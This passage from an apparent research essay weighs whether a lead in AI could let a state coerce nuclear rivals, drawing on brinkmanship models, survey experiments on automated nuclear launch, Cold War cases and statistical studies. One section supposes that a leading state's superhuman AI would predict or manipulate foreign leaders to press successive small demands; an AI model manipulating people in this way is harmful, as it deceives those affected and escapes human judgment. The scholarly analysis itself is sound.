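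Even a small doubt about the advisers' estimate considerably raises the prize needed to justify a strike. Suppose they tell a president that the strike has a 99% chance of success, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that they have made a basic mistake that would cause it to fail. She would then put the overall chance of success at about 89%. With the same costs as in the first column of the table, the lowest prize worth striking for rises from about 20 to about 134. Another decimal place in the advisers' estimate would hardly change this, because most of her doubt comes from the possibility that the estimate rests on a mistake.

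Secrecy makes the doubt harder to remove. Green and Long report that so few people have access to the most sensitive American programmes that players in classified war games sometimes have to take a capability on trust. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Commanders who have never worked with a system will struggle to plan around it, and a president's usual advisers may not have clearance to question the claims made for it. Holmes adds that a weapon whose operators never practise under realistic conditions may perform badly or not work at all.

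None of this would stop a government that was determined to believe that an AI had found its rival's weapons. The AI might have been right about everything else for years, and officials might come to trust it the way people trust a navigation system. Governments have made disastrous decisions on worse evidence. But for coercion to work, the rival also has to believe that the president is convinced, and the rival has even less access to the evidence than the president's advisers do.

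### Why a rival might refuse anyway

Threats do not succeed in proportion to the threatening state's power. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, notes that states usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, and that these threats often fail. He attributes this to reputation. A state that gives in shows that it can be coerced, so it has to consider the next demand as well as the current one.

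This can reverse the earlier example, in which counterforce let the leading state prevail. The rival had a stake of 50 and would accept a 5% risk of war, while the leading state would accept 20%. Suppose the rival now thinks that giving in would raise its chance of eventually losing its regime, which it values at 1,000, by 30 percentage points. That adds 300 to its stake, for a total of 350, so it will accept a 35% risk and the leading state will give up first. An increase of just over 15 points would have been enough.

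A state with a disarming capability has particular trouble calming this fear because it could still disarm the rival after the rival complied. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the general problem the assurance dilemma. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it the punishment, no matter how severe and credible the threat is. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul and colleagues argue that power is part of the problem, because it makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. They support this with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China, and conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint.

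Such a reputation would be hard to keep while building a disarming capability. The rival would also have an incentive to comply for now and rebuild its forces, and the leading state would know it. Demanding that the rival give up its weapons or submit to permanent inspection could prevent this, but it would leave the rival unprotected if the leading state broke its promise. Demands that protect the leading state's advantage are therefore among the hardest to achieve through threats.

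Refusing does not guarantee safety either. If the leading state can repeat the demand next year, or carry out its threat this year, the rival gains less by refusing. Reputation matters most when refusal would end the pressure, perhaps because the rival expects its vulnerability to end soon.

Sechser thinks challengers can overcome reputation costs by asking for less or by offering something in return, but strong states have less reason to moderate their demands. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, he models a threat as an ultimatum. The coercer demands a share of something the target owns, and if the target refuses, the two fight a war that harms both and gives the winner all of it. He concludes that greater military power encourages coercers to make riskier demands, which makes their threats more likely to fail.

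A small example of the same kind shows why. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100 to both sides, and each has a 50% chance of winning a war. The war would cost the rival either 10 or 40, with equal probability, and the leading state doesn't know which. If they fight, the rival expects to lose 50 in territory plus the cost of the war, so it will concede up to 60 if its cost is 10 and up to 90 if its cost is 40. If war would cost the leading state 40, its best choice is to demand 60, which the rival always accepts. If counterforce cuts that cost to 10, the best choice is to demand 90. That demand brings the leading state 65 on average instead of 60, but half the time the rival refuses and they go to war.

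So the capability benefits the leading state in this example but makes its threat less reliable. Consistent with this, Sechser's second finding is that coercers moderate their demands when they believe the target is highly resolved, so their threats succeed more often. A leading state that understood how much its rival feared for its regime might succeed regularly, mainly because it had reduced its demands.

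### Norms, allies and political control

As p approaches 100% in the strike formula, the threat of retaliation drops out and V* approaches I. Even a perfect strike would harm the attacker, and much of that harm would be political. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a state that used nuclear weapons, even against a country that couldn't retaliate, might face consequences including economic sanctions, a ruined reputation and long-term balancing by other states. Its leaders might also object on moral grounds. If all this brings I to 100, the table shows that no degree of technical reliability makes a strike worthwhile for a prize of 20.

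On these grounds, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". Winter-Levy makes a similar argument from the few years after 1945 when only the United States had nuclear weapons. American leaders didn't use them for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. They doubted that the public would tolerate one and didn't want to be seen as the aggressor in a new war.

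Allies could give the leading state further reason not to strike. Retaliation that can't reach its cities might still reach theirs, so they would have reason to oppose the strike and might refuse to let it use bases or radars on their territory. They could also welcome a threat that protected them but fear that it would be carried out, which would give the rival a reason to doubt it.

These restraints are real but may weaken. Scholars disagree about how strong the taboo on nuclear use is, and an AI-enabled strike that relied mostly on conventional weapons might not break it at all. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay's author says that a government that cares less about its own civilians will take the risk with a smaller military advantage. He fears that governments will have less reason to protect their people once machines do most of the work.

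Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that technological supremacy would bring political dominance, even if a disarming strike were possible. The United States had clear technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban, but it lost both wars after years of trying to impose its preferences. A rival without nuclear weapons could likewise refuse to obey, and the leading state would then have to bomb it further, occupy it or accept the refusal.

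Those wars are an imperfect comparison, because the United States never threatened either opponent with nuclear destruction and cared less about the outcome than its opponents did. Some demands also don't require an occupation, such as ending a blockade, withdrawing troops or shutting down a large data centre, and satellites could confirm much of the compliance. It would be far harder to control how a large country governs itself, or to stop it from secretly rebuilding its forces. The prediction that an AI lead would produce worldwide control depends on this harder kind of obedience.

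### Successive small demands

A rival is most likely to resist the largest demands, so the leading state could divide them into smaller ones, a tactic strategists call salami-slicing. Each demand is too small to justify nuclear war, but together they add up to something the rival would never have conceded at once. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States uses its AI advantage to build overwhelming conventional forces, persuade Chinese elites that a war over Taiwan would be unwinnable, and damage China's industry through attacks that Washington could deny one by one.

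The brinkmanship model shows why a leading state might split a large demand into small ones. Suppose a rival values its regime at 1,000 and would accept any risk of war to save it. If the leading state makes 50 successive demands, each worth 20 to the rival, the rival will accept only a 2% risk of war over each one. A leading state that would lose 100 in a war and values each demand at 8 will accept an 8% risk, so it wins every time. Without counterforce, it would lose 1,000 in a war and would accept only a 0.8% risk, less than the rival would.

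This works only as long as the rival considers each slice separately. Once it recognises the pattern, it sees the next slice as a threat to everything it has left, so it has much more at stake. The risk of war also accumulates. If each of 50 demands carries a 1% chance of war, the overall chance is about 40%. At one demand a month, the campaign would last more than four years, which might be long enough for the rival to hide its launchers or build new ones.

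The leading state also can't easily tell which slice will provoke escalation. The essay points out that the decision to escalate depends on perceptions of regime survival, domestic politics and even personal honour. A leader might absorb a lot of pressure and then react violently to a minor insult. The essay says the leading state's AI would therefore have to predict foreign leaders accurately or manipulate them. It tentatively predicts that superhuman AI will be very persuasive to people without AI help, but says leaders with trustworthy AI advisers of their own could resist.

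A state with a counterforce advantage could realistically gain something from it by making small demands. A rival that fears for its deterrent may well make concessions on trade, technology or a disputed reef rather than test whether its fear is justified. But much of the pressure in the essay's scenario doesn't depend on counterforce.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

AI might also strengthen nuclear threats by taking the decision to launch away from people. If a computer will fire automatically when the other side crosses a line, nobody can lose their nerve. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. In the brinkmanship model, automation leaves S and C unchanged but removes the option of giving up when the risk becomes too high.

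Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the other two, he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used them. In one version he would make the decision himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the attack. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order.

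The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. All of them read the vague threat, and about half then read each of the two explicit threats. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people. It was a harder test because participants were no longer told that a computer would have the final say. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who read all three versions.

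In the first experiment, when the threat was explicit, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation increased the effect. Participants who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. In the second experiment, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

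The politicians responded differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at almost the same level whether Putin decided (38.5%) or the machine did (39.1%), yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, without direct evidence, that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

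Explicit threats had drawbacks for the threatening state. They made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Members of the public also thought an automated system was over 13 points more likely to launch by mistake, although the MPs saw no significant difference. Fear of accidents can help the threatening side in brinkmanship, but that side would face the same risk.

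The experiments didn't test counterforce. They involved an imaginary crisis, and Britain kept its own nuclear weapons throughout. Participants also had confirmation that the automated system existed and was switched on, which a real government would lack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge that a state could bluff. Even a state that wasn't bluffing would be unlikely to prove it by sharing its source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it.

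The findings still count against the expectation that counterforce would make threats one-sided. A state doesn't need a lead in AI to automate nuclear launches, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to appeal most to states that fear losing their leaders in a first strike. If a rival automated its launches because it feared an AI-enabled disarming strike, the leading state would be making demands of a government that could no longer be sure of stopping its own retaliation.

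## Checking the answer against past nuclear advantages

If large nuclear advantages brought coercive power, the leaders of states that have held them should have made demands, but they rarely did. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked for every case since 1945 in which a state demanded that an opponent change its behaviour and backed this with a nuclear threat, either in words or by doing something visible with its forces. They found ten threats and judged that three plausibly worked.

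| Year | Threat | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | US to Japan | Surrender | Success |
| 1956 | USSR to Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | They left, very likely for other reasons |
| 1958 | USSR to US, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1961 | USSR to US, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1962 | US to USSR | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success |
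| June 1969 | USSR to China | Return to border talks | Failure |
| August 1969 | USSR to China | Return to border talks | Success |
| October 1969 | US to USSR and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure |
| 1973 | US to Egypt | Drop a request for US and Soviet troops | Egypt dropped it, very likely for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | End support for cross-border terrorism | Minimal short-term compliance, then failure |

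Even in the three successes, the nuclear threat may not have been the only cause. Several of the ten cases are also weak evidence about the effects of superiority, because the Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power when it made its demands over Berlin. Some of the best evidence comes from years when the stronger side made no nuclear threat.

### The American monopoly

Japan didn't know that the United States had an atomic bomb until the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. President Truman then warned that more bombs would follow unless Japan surrendered. Japan announced its surrender nine days later, after the Soviet Union had declared war on it and the United States had dropped a second bomb. Historians still argue about which of these events mattered most. Japan had also lost most of its navy and many of its cities by then, so its surrender is weak evidence about what a threat could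 extract from an undefeated great power.

For the next four years no other state had nuclear weapons, but the monopoly gave the United States only a limited military advantage. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, and it kept the number so secret that Truman did not get a formal briefing on it until April 1947. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the chiefs wrote this assumption into their emergency war plan. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

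American leaders got very little from Moscow in these years. In 1946 they proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections that would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme, and Stalin's government refused. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin even though he had no nuclear weapons. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain. This was the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year. The airlift is a simpler explanation for his decision than atomic diplomacy, which some American officials credited. Downes and Glaser also classify the American signal as deterrence, since it warned Stalin not to go further.

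Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of a preventive war on the Soviet Union became widespread after 1945 and influenced planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it, because attacking first went against a strong American ideal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons, which is almost exactly the form of coercion that people now imagine for AI. No American president issued such an ultimatum.

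### A wasting asset

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A Wasting Asset* examines the next five years, when American officials knew they were ahead and expected to lose the lead. He argues that preventive war interested officials at much higher levels of the U.S. government than historians had assumed.

By June 1950 the nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States, which had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could reach the United States only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. That August, the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a public speech proposing that the United States start a war to compel cooperation for peace, but the Truman administration disowned it.

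NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that set out Truman's military build-up, rejected a preventive attack on both moral and military grounds. It said the idea was repugnant to many Americans, and that an atomic attack alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender. The military objection weakened over the next few years as the American stockpile passed 1,000 weapons and the hydrogen bomb arrived. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether the United States might have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally ruled out preventive war. Eisenhower doubted, among other things, that anyone would know what to do with a devastated Soviet Union after winning.

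These years count against the idea that leaders will automatically exploit an advantage they expect to lose. They are weaker evidence about a disarming strike, because the United States could not have been sure of finding every Soviet bomb and could not have stopped the Soviet army. A state that leads in AI might be able to do both, but it would still face Eisenhower's problem of what to do after winning.

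The United States came closest to exploiting its nuclear lead in the Korean War. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later claimed that nuclear threats had brought China to accept an armistice in 1953. Downes and Glaser exclude the case because none of the accounts of how Washington delivered those threats is convincing. Stalin had also died that March, and his successors wanted the war to end. China had no nuclear weapons, yet it fought the United States for more than two years before accepting terms that left Korea divided.

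### The first-strike study of 1961

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Western powers accept a new status for West Berlin by the end of the year. He had boasted about his long-range missiles for several years, and many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead. American reconnaissance satellites then showed it had very few. A US intelligence estimate that September put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at 10 to 25, and the true figure was lower. The United States had held the advantage for some time before better intelligence revealed it. Better AI analysis of existing intelligence could also reveal an advantage that a state already has.

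Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, studied whether the United States could use this advantage in a first strike. The official war plan would have killed more than half the Soviet population. Kaysen outlined a much smaller surprise attack, in which about 55 bombers would fly low to avoid radar and strike 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases and up to eight missile sites. He thought it would probably kill fewer than a million people.

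This was perhaps the best opportunity any president had for a disarming strike against the Soviet Union. The targets were few and fixed, and Soviet missiles took hours to prepare for launch. But even with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of the 80 bases and sites, the attack would have had only about a 45% chance of destroying them all. Estimates of American deaths from surviving Soviet weapons ranged from a few million to more than ten million. The plan also left intact hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach Western Europe. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest aides, reportedly told Kaysen that he was crazy.

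Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to send his commanders written questions that month about whether they could achieve surprise. He didn't order a strike or use the threat of one to demand anything new from Khrushchev. On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, described American superiority in a public speech that the White House had approved. The speech came too late to explain why Khrushchev dropped the deadline, but he already knew how weak his own forces were and may have suspected that Washington knew too. He had also solved his most urgent problem in August, when East Germany began building the Berlin Wall to stop its citizens from leaving.

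American nuclear superiority probably helped the Western powers stay in West Berlin, which was a success for deterrence. But it did not make the Soviet Union give up anything it already held, and the wall stayed. Many historians think Gilpatric's speech contributed to Khrushchev's decision the next spring to send missiles to Cuba, where shorter-range weapons could reach American cities. If so, revealing the American advantage encouraged the Soviet Union to try a quick but dangerous way to restore the balance.

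### The Cuban missile crisis

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads in October 1962 and the Soviet Union about 300. After American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that Khrushchev remove them. On 24 October, American forces moved to their second-highest level of alert. Khrushchev agreed four days later to withdraw the missiles.

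The Cuban missile crisis is the best case for the view that nuclear superiority helps to compel a rival. Downes and Glaser think superiority may have mattered because Khrushchev, expecting to install the missiles before anyone noticed, had ignored or heavily discounted the nuclear balance when he decided to send them. Once Kennedy found out, he had to give it full weight.

But Khrushchev also won concessions. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, so it could have invaded or bombed the island without nuclear weapons. In 1982 McNamara and five other former officials wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor, because nuclear war would have been an unprecedented catastrophe for both sides even in 1962. They had reasons to play down superiority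 during the arms debates of the 1980s, but their caution during the crisis fits their account, and superiority may have frightened Khrushchev more than it emboldened Kennedy.

During the crisis, Kennedy also had to decide whether to launch a conventional counterforce attack, and on 21 October he asked his commanders about bombing the missiles. According to McNamara's notes, General Maxwell Taylor said the best they could offer was to destroy 90% of the known missiles, and the known missiles were probably no more than 60% of the total. By these figures, a successful attack would have destroyed about 54% of the missiles on the island. Kennedy chose the blockade, even though the United States had complete control of the air over a small island 150 kilometres from Florida.

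The Americans also didn't know that the Soviet Union had brought roughly 100 shorter-range nuclear weapons to Cuba, which an invasion force might have faced on the beaches. Kennedy's advisers knew they might have missed some missiles, but they largely didn't account for these shorter-range weapons.

### Soviet threats against China

The closest case to counterforce coercion of a nuclear rival is the Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the two armies fought there again two weeks later. China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and probably had several dozen weapons, but none that could reliably reach Moscow. The Soviet Union, which had thousands of weapons, wanted China to return to border talks.

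Downes and Glaser identify two Soviet threats. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China still refused to talk. In August, Soviet officials began asking other governments how they would react to a strike on those facilities. One official asked an American diplomat over lunch in Washington. The head of the CIA then told journalists about these inquiries, and the story soon became public.

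Michael Gerson's study *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* treats this as the point at which Chinese leaders began to take the danger seriously. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and formal talks opened in October. By this account, China's small, exposed arsenal did not protect it from the threat, and China gave way once it believed that a stronger rival might destroy it.

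The concession was small, however. China agreed to talks, which went on for years without a settlement. The two governments signed a border agreement in 1991 that gave Zhenbao to China. Sechser and Fuhrmann, whose statistical work is discussed below, accept the case as a success for nuclear compellence but call the Soviet victory "feeble". Conventional forces may explain part of that victory, since Moscow had moved many divisions to the border and had beaten Chinese troops in another clash, in Xinjiang, that August.

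Agreeing to talk also did little to calm China's leaders. In October, they left Beijing because they feared that the arrival of the Soviet negotiators would be cover for a surprise attack, and the armed forces went on alert. China went on to build a huge network of shelters. It also turned to the United States, the Soviet Union's main enemy, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. The Soviet Union got some negotiations, but it also helped to create a partnership against itself that lasted for the rest of the Cold War.

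Moscow never carried out the strike, although China's arsenal was about as easy a target as any nuclear state's has been. Soviet leaders would have had to find every weapon and then perhaps fight a long war against a country of 800 million people, and they could not get Washington's approval. Even so, the crisis is better evidence than the American cases that AI-enabled coercion could work, mainly when the leading state faces a small arsenal and asks for something modest.

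### Tracking Soviet submarines

The United States' success in tracking Soviet missile submarines was much closer to the advantage an AI lead might provide. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the United States became far better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars believed, and that second-strike forces have therefore been more vulnerable than the standard theory assumes.

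Geography greatly helped the United States track Soviet missile submarines. The Yankee class, introduced in the late 1960s, carried missiles with a range of roughly 2,500 to 3,000 kilometres, so these submarines had to cross the Atlantic or Pacific to threaten most American cities. On the way they passed over American listening arrays on the seabed. In 1978 the submarine USS *Batfish* followed one of them for 44 days, apparently without being noticed. But by then the Soviet navy already had Delta-class submarines, introduced about five years after the Yankee class, whose missiles could hit the United States from waters near home.

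Washington could not base a demand on a success that it kept secret, but the Soviet Union's land-based missiles may have been a greater obstacle than secrecy. In the late 1970s, about 1,400 of these missiles carried most Soviet strategic warheads. They would have remained even if the United States had sunk every Soviet submarine, and the Soviet Union could have launched many of them before American warheads arrived. The part of the Soviet arsenal outside the submarine fleet was also growing.

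Concessions that this advantage produced are hard to find. The Soviet Union still sent weapons and advisers to wars in Africa in the 1970s and invaded Afghanistan in 1979. In the 1980s the US Navy openly planned to attack Soviet missile submarines in their home waters during a conventional war. This may have helped push Mikhail Gorbachev towards arms control, but the Soviet economy and his own views are better-documented reasons.

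The effort does show that governments thought the nuclear balance was worth a lot of money. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* notes that rational states would have no reason to care who was ahead if mutual destruction made the balance irrelevant. In practice, states have repeatedly tried to undermine each other's forces. But a government might do this to limit damage if deterrence failed, or because its armed forces wanted the equipment, without expecting to win concessions.

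### The statistical dispute

Case studies leave a lot of room for interpretation, so political scientists have also used statistics. Two studies in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* seem to contradict each other.

Kroenig looked at 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He divided them into 52 dyads, each recording how one state fared against one opponent, and counted a state as superior if it had more nuclear warheads. Superior states achieved their basic goals in 14 of 26 dyads (54%), and inferior states in 4 of 26 (15%). He reports that superiority is still associated with success after controlling for conventional military power and for how states choose which crises to enter.

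A chapter of his later book, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, uses the same 52 dyads and describes superior states as "over ten times more likely" to achieve their goals. If an inferior state has a 15% chance of winning, this can only refer to odds, because ten times that probability would be 150%. Multiplying the odds by ten raises the chance to about 64%, which would still be a very large effect.

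The sample has fewer independent cases than the figure of 52 dyads suggests, because the dyads are 26 pairs of states, each counted once from either side, and several pairs can come from the same crisis. If the Soviet Union backs down to the United States, Britain and France together, that is mostly one decision, but it counts as three pairs. Recoding three of the superior states' 14 wins would cut their success rate from 54% to 42%. This is one reason to take seriously the finding by Higgins and colleagues that the result is fragile.

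*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) instead examined compellent threats by states with and without nuclear weapons. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, nuclear states made 50 of the 210 threats and succeeded in 10 (20%), while non-nuclear states succeeded 32% of the time. Nuclear states did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding in only 16% of those cases.

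The 12-point gap does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. If all the threats were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 25 points worse to 1 point better for nuclear states. Nuclear powers also differ from other states in many ways that affect how often their threats succeed. For example, they tend to have strong conventional forces and to get involved in distant disputes that matter more to the target than to them.

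The two studies partly measure different things. A state can win a crisis, in Kroenig's sense, by keeping what it already has, as the Western powers did in Berlin. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only attempts to change the target's behaviour. Both results could be correct if superiority helps states resist demands more than it helps them make demands. The claim about AI concerns making demands, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is more relevant to it. They also find that a larger arsenal does not help the state making the threat when the target has nuclear weapons.

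Most of the cases in both studies contain no nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser applied their definition to both datasets and found nuclear threats in only 12% of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 50 cases and 17% of Kroenig's 52. Including the other cases makes sense if, as many scholars believe, nuclear weapons affect every dispute even when nobody mentions them. *Standoffs*, a chapter in Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, sets out this belief in order to test it. If the belief is wrong, most of the cases are not evidence about nuclear coercion.

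Warhead counts are also a poor measure of a state's ability to disarm its rival. David Logan's article *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* criticises the reliance on them and focuses more on what forces can do and how leaders perceive them. Suppose one state has 30,000 warheads against a rival's 3,000, of which 500 would survive any attack. Another has 300 against a rival's 30, all kept at two airfields. Both states have a tenfold advantage, but only the second might be able to disarm its rival. A study that treats them alike could miss a large effect of disarming capabilities, or credit warheads with the effect of something else, such as wealth.

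Coding decisions matter even more in a small sample. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley questions whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings depend on arbitrary choices, such as which state counts as the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev started the crisis by sending the missiles, but Kennedy made the demand. Sechser and Fuhrmann also count the Suez Crisis as a successful compellent threat with an implied nuclear threat, whereas Downes and Glaser think Britain and France withdrew for other reasons. American financial pressure on Britain was certainly one of them. Counting every case in which the target complied as a success would raise the success rate in the table from 30% to 50%.

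Even with perfect coding, ten threats are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, a study would need about 42 threats of each kind. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* describes it as unsurprising that results change with the method and the choice of cases, and these small numbers support that view.

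### Selection effects

A more basic problem is that states choose which threats to make, so success rates can mislead. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives an example. Suppose strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand only 30%, and each kind of demand succeeds half the time. Comparing only success rates would make strength look useless, even though strong states get three times as much from each success. The bargaining example in the previous section worked in the same way, because counterforce led the stronger state to make a larger demand that failed more often.

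Rivals' choices also affect which disputes lead to threats. Suppose a superior state has 100 disputes with weaker rivals. In 80, the rival sees that it would lose and gives way before anyone makes a threat. In the other 20, the rival is unusually determined, and only half of the threats succeed. A dataset of threats would show a 50% success rate, although the superior state got its way in 90 of the 100 disputes.

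Downes and Glaser doubt that many such silent concessions have happened. A state would give up something important in advance only under serious pressure, and historians would probably have noticed. It would also do better to wait for an actual threat, since it could usually still concede then. This argument is persuasive for large concessions, such as giving up territory, but less so for smaller ones, such as not sending weapons to an ally, because a government may never record that it considered the idea.

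Selection also affects which states have larger arsenals. Beardsley points out in the H-Diplo review that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons. An ambitious state might also make demands that are harder to win, which would make its weapons look less useful than they are. A state surrounded by enemies might care more about each dispute and win more often, which would make its weapons look more useful.

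Downes and Glaser use selection to explain why the nuclear balance may matter in some crises and not in others. When a crisis escalates gradually, both sides know the balance from the start, and a state worried about it can back down early. The states that remain tend to be well matched in some combination of strength and determination, so the balance no longer predicts who wins. But when a nuclear threat comes as a surprise, the target had no chance to take it into account, so a large advantage should help the state making the threat. They developed the same argument in a later article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026).

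If they are right, AI could make threats more effective than past superiority did. A state that suddenly revealed during a dispute that it could find its rival's launchers would change a balance the rival had relied on. The advantage would be much smaller if the rival had watched the lead grow for years, because it would have avoided the disputes it expected to lose. But very little evidence supports this prediction. Four of the ten threats involved surprise, and the two that worked were against Japan in 1945 and over Cuba, where surprise explains only part of the result.

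### The case that has never occurred

No state has ever had a confirmed ability to disarm a rival with a large, mature nuclear arsenal. Kennedy may have had a fair chance of destroying the Soviet long-range force, but that force was still very small. The Soviet Union threatened a Chinese force that had barely begun to develop. Once either target had even hundreds of well-protected weapons, nobody had a plan with close to a 99% chance of success.

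Past failures don't refute the strongest claim about AI, which is that it will make a disarming strike nearly certain to succeed. Under the strike formula from the previous section, a threat over moderate stakes is believable only when the whole operation is very likely to work. No state that tried to coerce a nuclear rival has come close to having such a reliable strike option. People who accept the claim about AI and people who think such a strike is impossible would therefore both have predicted Eisenhower's and Kennedy's caution.

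Disputes between nuclear powers and non-nuclear states offer an indirect test. A state whose weapons were completely exposed would resemble a non-nuclear state in one respect, since neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The 16% success rate against non-nuclear targets suggests that removing retaliation is not enough to make demands succeed. North Vietnam, for example, refused a US demand in 1964. But an earlier study by Beardsley and Victor Asal, which Downes and Glaser summarise, covered 79 pairs of states in 36 crises and found that a state with a nuclear monopoly was more likely to prevail. That advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons. The two results support different conclusions even on this simpler question, partly because one study counts threats and the other counts crises.

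The comparison with non-nuclear states also has limits. In most of those disputes, the nuclear power cared only moderately about the issue and could have used conventional forces, so few of its opponents expected a nuclear attack. A government that had spent years and a great deal of money gaining the ability to disarm China or Russia would presumably care much more. China or Russia might also fire its nuclear weapons before losing them, a risk that did not exist with North Vietnam because it had none.

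## What the rival could do before the lead is complete

In most of these past cases, the stronger state was deciding whether to exploit its advantage. Here, a nuclear-armed state that is falling behind in AI must decide whether to try to stop the leader. Its deterrent still works, but the state may expect to lose it within a few years, and any attempt will be safest while it can still retaliate.

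### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was that a settlement may not last. A state that is growing stronger can promise to leave its rival alone, but both sides know it will be free to break that promise once it is strong enough. Robert Powell later showed that this problem is worst when power shifts rapidly and by a large amount. If the shift is big enough, nothing the rising state can offer today makes up for what the rival expects to lose later.

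The state leading in AI would have to promise never to use its future capability to disarm or subordinate the rival. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before it has artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would bind it afterwards, because the normal mechanisms of international pressure would no longer apply.

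Suppose, for example, that subordination would do the rival 1,000 units of harm, and that its chance of being subordinated if it does nothing is q. Some action would do it c units of harm, including the expected harm from retaliation, and would have a chance s of stopping the leader. Acting is better than doing nothing if c is less than s × q × 1,000.

Suppose the rival would lose 20 by attempting sabotage, which works 30% of the time, and 300 by launching a missile strike, which works 60% of the time. Sabotage is then worthwhile if q is above about 7%, and a strike is better than doing nothing if q is above 50%. With q at 60%, the rival would lose 600 on average by doing nothing, 540 by striking and 440 by sabotage, so it would choose sabotage. If the rival were 90% sure that the leader would keep a promise of restraint, q would fall to 6%, and even sabotage would not be worthwhile. Both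 states would be better off, but the leader has no way to make the rival that sure.

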